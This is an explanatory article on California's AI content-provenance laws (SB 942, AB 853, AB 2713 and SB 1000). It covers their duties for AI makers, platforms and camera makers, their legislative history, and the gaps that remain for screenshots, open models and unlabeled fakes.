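SB 942 placed duties only on covered providers, the makers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) required them to put a latent disclosure in every image, video or sound recording their systems created. The disclosure had to give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, and it had to be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Companies also had to give users the option of including a manifest disclosure, and provide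 a free public tool for checking whether their systems had made or altered a file.

The law does not cover AI-written text, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The checking tools are also of limited use by themselves, because each company's tool only has to recognize that company's content. Someone who doubts a picture may have to try several tools, and most people scrolling through social media will not use them at all.

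### What AB 853 added

Committee staff wrote in April 2025 that three steps could in theory solve the problem: label all AI content as fake, label everything from recording devices as real, and make social media platforms show the labels. SB 942 already covered the first step for the largest AI companies. AB 853 used parts of AB 3211 to cover the other two, according to the staff analysis in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025).

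The staff thought labeling real content was especially promising. Anyone can download an open-source AI model, but a limited number of companies make cameras and phones, so the state can more easily enforce rules on those companies. Their devices also produce far less content than AI systems can.

The table shows the duties in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), as Newsom signed it. A 2026 law, SB 1000, has since changed the duty in the first row.

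| Who | Threshold | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | Over 1 million monthly users | The SB 942 duties | August 2, 2026, instead of January 1 |
| Large online platforms | Over 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data that meets recognized standards, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that host AI models | None | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
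| Makers of capture devices | Devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 | Add a latent disclosure by default, with the maker, device and time | January 1, 2028 |

The law exempts internet and phone carriers, and companies that only assemble cameras. A messaging service counts as a large platform only if it lets a user send content to more than 100 people at once. SB 942 had already exempted products that consist only of games, television, films or "interactive experiences" not made by users.

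The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation for AI makers, large platforms and device makers. A company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is a small sum for Google or Meta. The total could be much larger if a court treated every unmarked image as a separate violation, which the law does not specify. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. The state Department of Justice expected to need four more employees to enforce AB 853, at a cost of up to about $1 million.

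### How the Legislature changed AB 853

AB 853's first substantive text, in March 2025, required platforms to keep provenance data and device makers to offer it. Wicks's Appropriations Committee put the bill on the suspense file on May 7 and passed it with amendments on May 23. According to the successive texts that CalMatters publishes, the amendments broadened the bill by adding a specified label for platforms to use, the ban on hosting unmarked AI systems, and a ban on tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures. Wicks was the bill's author and the committee's chair, so she presumably wanted the changes.

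The Senate amendments of September 5 removed or narrowed many of these provisions. They deleted the specified label, letting platforms design their own displays, and the ban on removal tools, although Wicks had argued for a similar ban in AB 3211. They limited the hosting ban to sites that knowingly break it and the platforms' duties to data that meets recognized standards. They also exempted devices already on the market and delayed the start of the whole AI Transparency Act by seven months.

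The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy was again the sponsor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists Consumer Reports and Truepic, a company that verifies photographs, among the supporters. The opponents included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Recording Industry Association of America.

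The Consumer Technology Association complained that the bill regulated "before the tools for compliance are widely available". TechNet and the computer industry group wanted each device maker to offer provenance data in at least one product rather than in every device. They had a point about cameras, since in April 2025 the committee's staff knew of Nikon and Leica cameras that could attach provenance data, but of no smartphone that could.

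The final bill largely met this objection. It gave device makers until 2028 and requires them to comply only as far as the technology and widely adopted standards allow. The drawback is that the industry has a large say over how much the law requires, because technology companies help write the standards. The most likely standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC. The law does not name C2PA, but in *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* (2025), Consumer Reports expected AB 853 to speed up the adoption of standards like C2PA's.

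Wicks said the bill would "help mitigate some of the harmful impacts of AI-generated content" by giving users more information about its source. Her sponsor praised her "tenacious stewardship" of the bill in Tech Policy Press' *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* (2025).

AB 853 passed the Assembly 58 to 2 in June and the Senate 30 to 6 on September 11. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day, 60 to 4, and Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025. The history in LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists no message from him.

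### AB 2713 and the piracy complaint

AB 853 gave platforms three ways to let users inspect provenance data. A platform could display the data, link to a site that does, or let users download the content with the data attached. Groups representing copyright owners told Wicks that the download option would make piracy easier. If a studio posted a film clip on a social network, for example, the network could comply by letting every viewer download it.

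The danger was limited, because no platform had to choose that option. But removing the option took little away from viewers, who do not need a copy of a clip to find out where it came from.

Wicks first responded by making downloads "subject to any applicable federal copyright laws", which added little because those laws applied anyway. In April 2026 she agreed to a better solution, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Under AB 2713, a platform can let users download the provenance data without the content, but the data must be in a format that people cannot easily attach to something else. Otherwise someone could attach the data from a real flood photograph to a fake one.

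AB 2713 made two other important changes to the platforms' duties:

- AB 853 already prohibited platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that people upload or that the platform distributes. AB 2713 extended the ban to content that people download. If a viewer saves an AI-made picture and posts it elsewhere, the data should now travel with it.
- Platforms can ignore data that neither meets nor works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. AB 853 had covered only data that met such specifications, so the new wording is slightly broader.

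The bill also covers data "otherwise associated with" a file. That could include data in an outside database that a watermark points to, which would help when a file has lost its metadata. Platforms do not have to keep or show personal information.

Wicks said the bill would make platforms share provenance information in a way that "protects content creators". The Recording Industry Association of America, which had opposed AB 853, supported AB 2713, as did the Motion Picture Association. No organization opposed AB 2713. According to CalMatters (2026), it passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 78 to 0. It never went through Wicks's Appropriations Committee. The April staff analysis marked it as fiscal, but the Legislature classed the amended version as nonfiscal.

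Newsom signed AB 2713 on September 30, 2026. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a measure "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among that day's new laws. If this refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad. The bill's ban covers large platforms, not ordinary users, and applies only when a platform acts knowingly and only as far as compliance is technically feasible.

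### SB 1000 and the European rules

Becker's SB 1000 became law on the same day and took effect immediately. It rewrote the duties of AI makers, and the largest change was to remove the threshold of 1 million users. Any maker of a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. The final text, in CalMatters (2026), also made these changes:

- AI makers no longer have to offer a manifest disclosure. That duty had been in force for less than two months.
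- The latent disclosure must say whether the system created the content or altered it. Makers do not have to mark "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing or changing the brightness.
- An AI maker can send users to another company's checking tool instead of building its own.
- The entertainment exemption now covers only video games.

SB 1000 also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California had pointed out that some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. A label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal that they have a disability. From 2029, the latent disclosure must indicate whether a system is mainly assistive technology. This may stop their words from being mistaken for synthetic speech, but it seems likely to make their disability more obvious.

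The August 2, 2026 start date matched the European Union's. The chairs of the group that drafted the marking rules in the EU's code of practice said California's law had played "an instrumental role" in their work and that the two sets of rules were aligned. Their statement appears in a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which gets the California start date wrong by a day. If the rules are as close as the chairs say, a company can build one marking system for both markets, which makes compliance cheaper and gives the company less reason to withhold the feature elsewhere.

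### One AI-made image in 2027

Suppose that in February 2027 someone uses a popular image generator to make a picture of a flooded street in Oakland, then posts it on a large social network as a real photograph.

1. **Creation.** The generator adds a latent disclosure with its maker's name, the system and version, the time, an identifier and a statement that the system created the picture. The picture can still look exactly like a photograph, because the law does not require a visible label.
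2. **Upload.** The network checks the file for provenance data that meets or works with recognized standards. It must not knowingly strip the data, even if it compresses the picture or makes smaller copies.
3. **Display.** The network tells viewers whether the data identifies the picture as AI-made. It also names the system and says whether a digital signature is attached. This information must be clear and conspicuous, but the law does not say where it must appear or what words to use.
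4. **Inspection.** A viewer who wants more detail can see the rest of the data on the network, follow a link to it or download it, depending on which method the network has chosen.

The second and third steps are the least certain. The committee's staff warned in April 2025 that files could lose their provenance data on platforms without compatible software. They also found that Meta was already using C2PA data to label AI content on its platforms but was not letting users see the data. That suggests large platforms can comply if they choose. On August 3, 2026, the day after the AI makers' duties began, Meta and Google did not respond when a reporter asked whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

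### Harder cases

If a viewer posts a screenshot of the fake flood picture, the network can identify it only if an invisible watermark survives and works with a recognized standard. Otherwise the network has nothing to report, and the law does not require it to guess. The AI maker may be at fault, because its disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. Metadata alone would be unlikely to meet that test.

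Becker warned in 2026 that AI companies might adopt new watermarks that platforms had no duty to read. SB 1000 now requires AI makers to use disclosures that work with "widely recognized industry standards", so a company that used a private watermark only it could read would be breaking the law. Platforms could still ignore that watermark, however. The company's checking tool would recognize the picture, but a viewer would have to guess which company's tool to try.

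The two laws still leave a small gap. A platform has to read a mark only if its specification is widely adopted and comes from an established standards body, so an AI maker could follow a recognized industry standard whose marks platforms don't have to read.

A Berkeley student who posted an image model on Hugging Face had no duties under SB 942, because the model had far fewer than 1 million users. Under SB 1000, the student must add latent disclosures where technically feasible and provide a checking tool or direct users to one. From January 2027, Hugging Face must not knowingly offer the model if it lacks the disclosures.

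This brings back much of AB 3211's problem with open models, including that strangers may be able to switch off the marking. The penalty could also bankrupt a student within weeks, while Google would barely notice the total after a year.

A neighbor photographs a real flood in 2027 with a phone bought in 2024. The phone adds no standard provenance data, and the law will never require its maker to add any. The network can tell viewers only that the photograph has no such data, the same thing it would tell them about the screenshot of the fake. Phones first produced from 2028 will label photographs by default, but many people will keep older phones for years.

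### Do labels make unlabeled fakes more convincing?

Becker dropped the manifest disclosure, a visible label, because people may assume that labeled content is suspect and unlabeled content is authentic, although neither follows. As AI companies get better at labeling, unlabeled fakes may look more convincing.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to losing the option of a manifest disclosure. It argued that these disclosures are still the easiest way for consumers to see quickly where content came from, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June staff analysis of SB 1000. This is true, but the option gave little protection against deception because the person making the content decided whether to use it, and a scammer would have chosen not to.

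Dropping AB 3211's "unknown provenance" label does not solve Becker's problem either. From January 2027, large platforms must tell viewers when provenance data identifies a picture as AI-made, and viewers may wrongly conclude that pictures without that notice are real. The AB 3211 label would at least have warned people not to trust such pictures automatically. AB 853 and AB 2713 require platforms to show whether provenance data is attached, but not to explain that a picture without it may still be AI-made.

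Labelling real photographs is a better answer. If most new cameras and phones attach signed data, viewers can look for evidence that a picture is real instead of relying on the absence of a warning. This will help only once such data is common, and it will also make people more suspicious of genuine pictures from older phones, including some taken by witnesses who cannot afford a new one.
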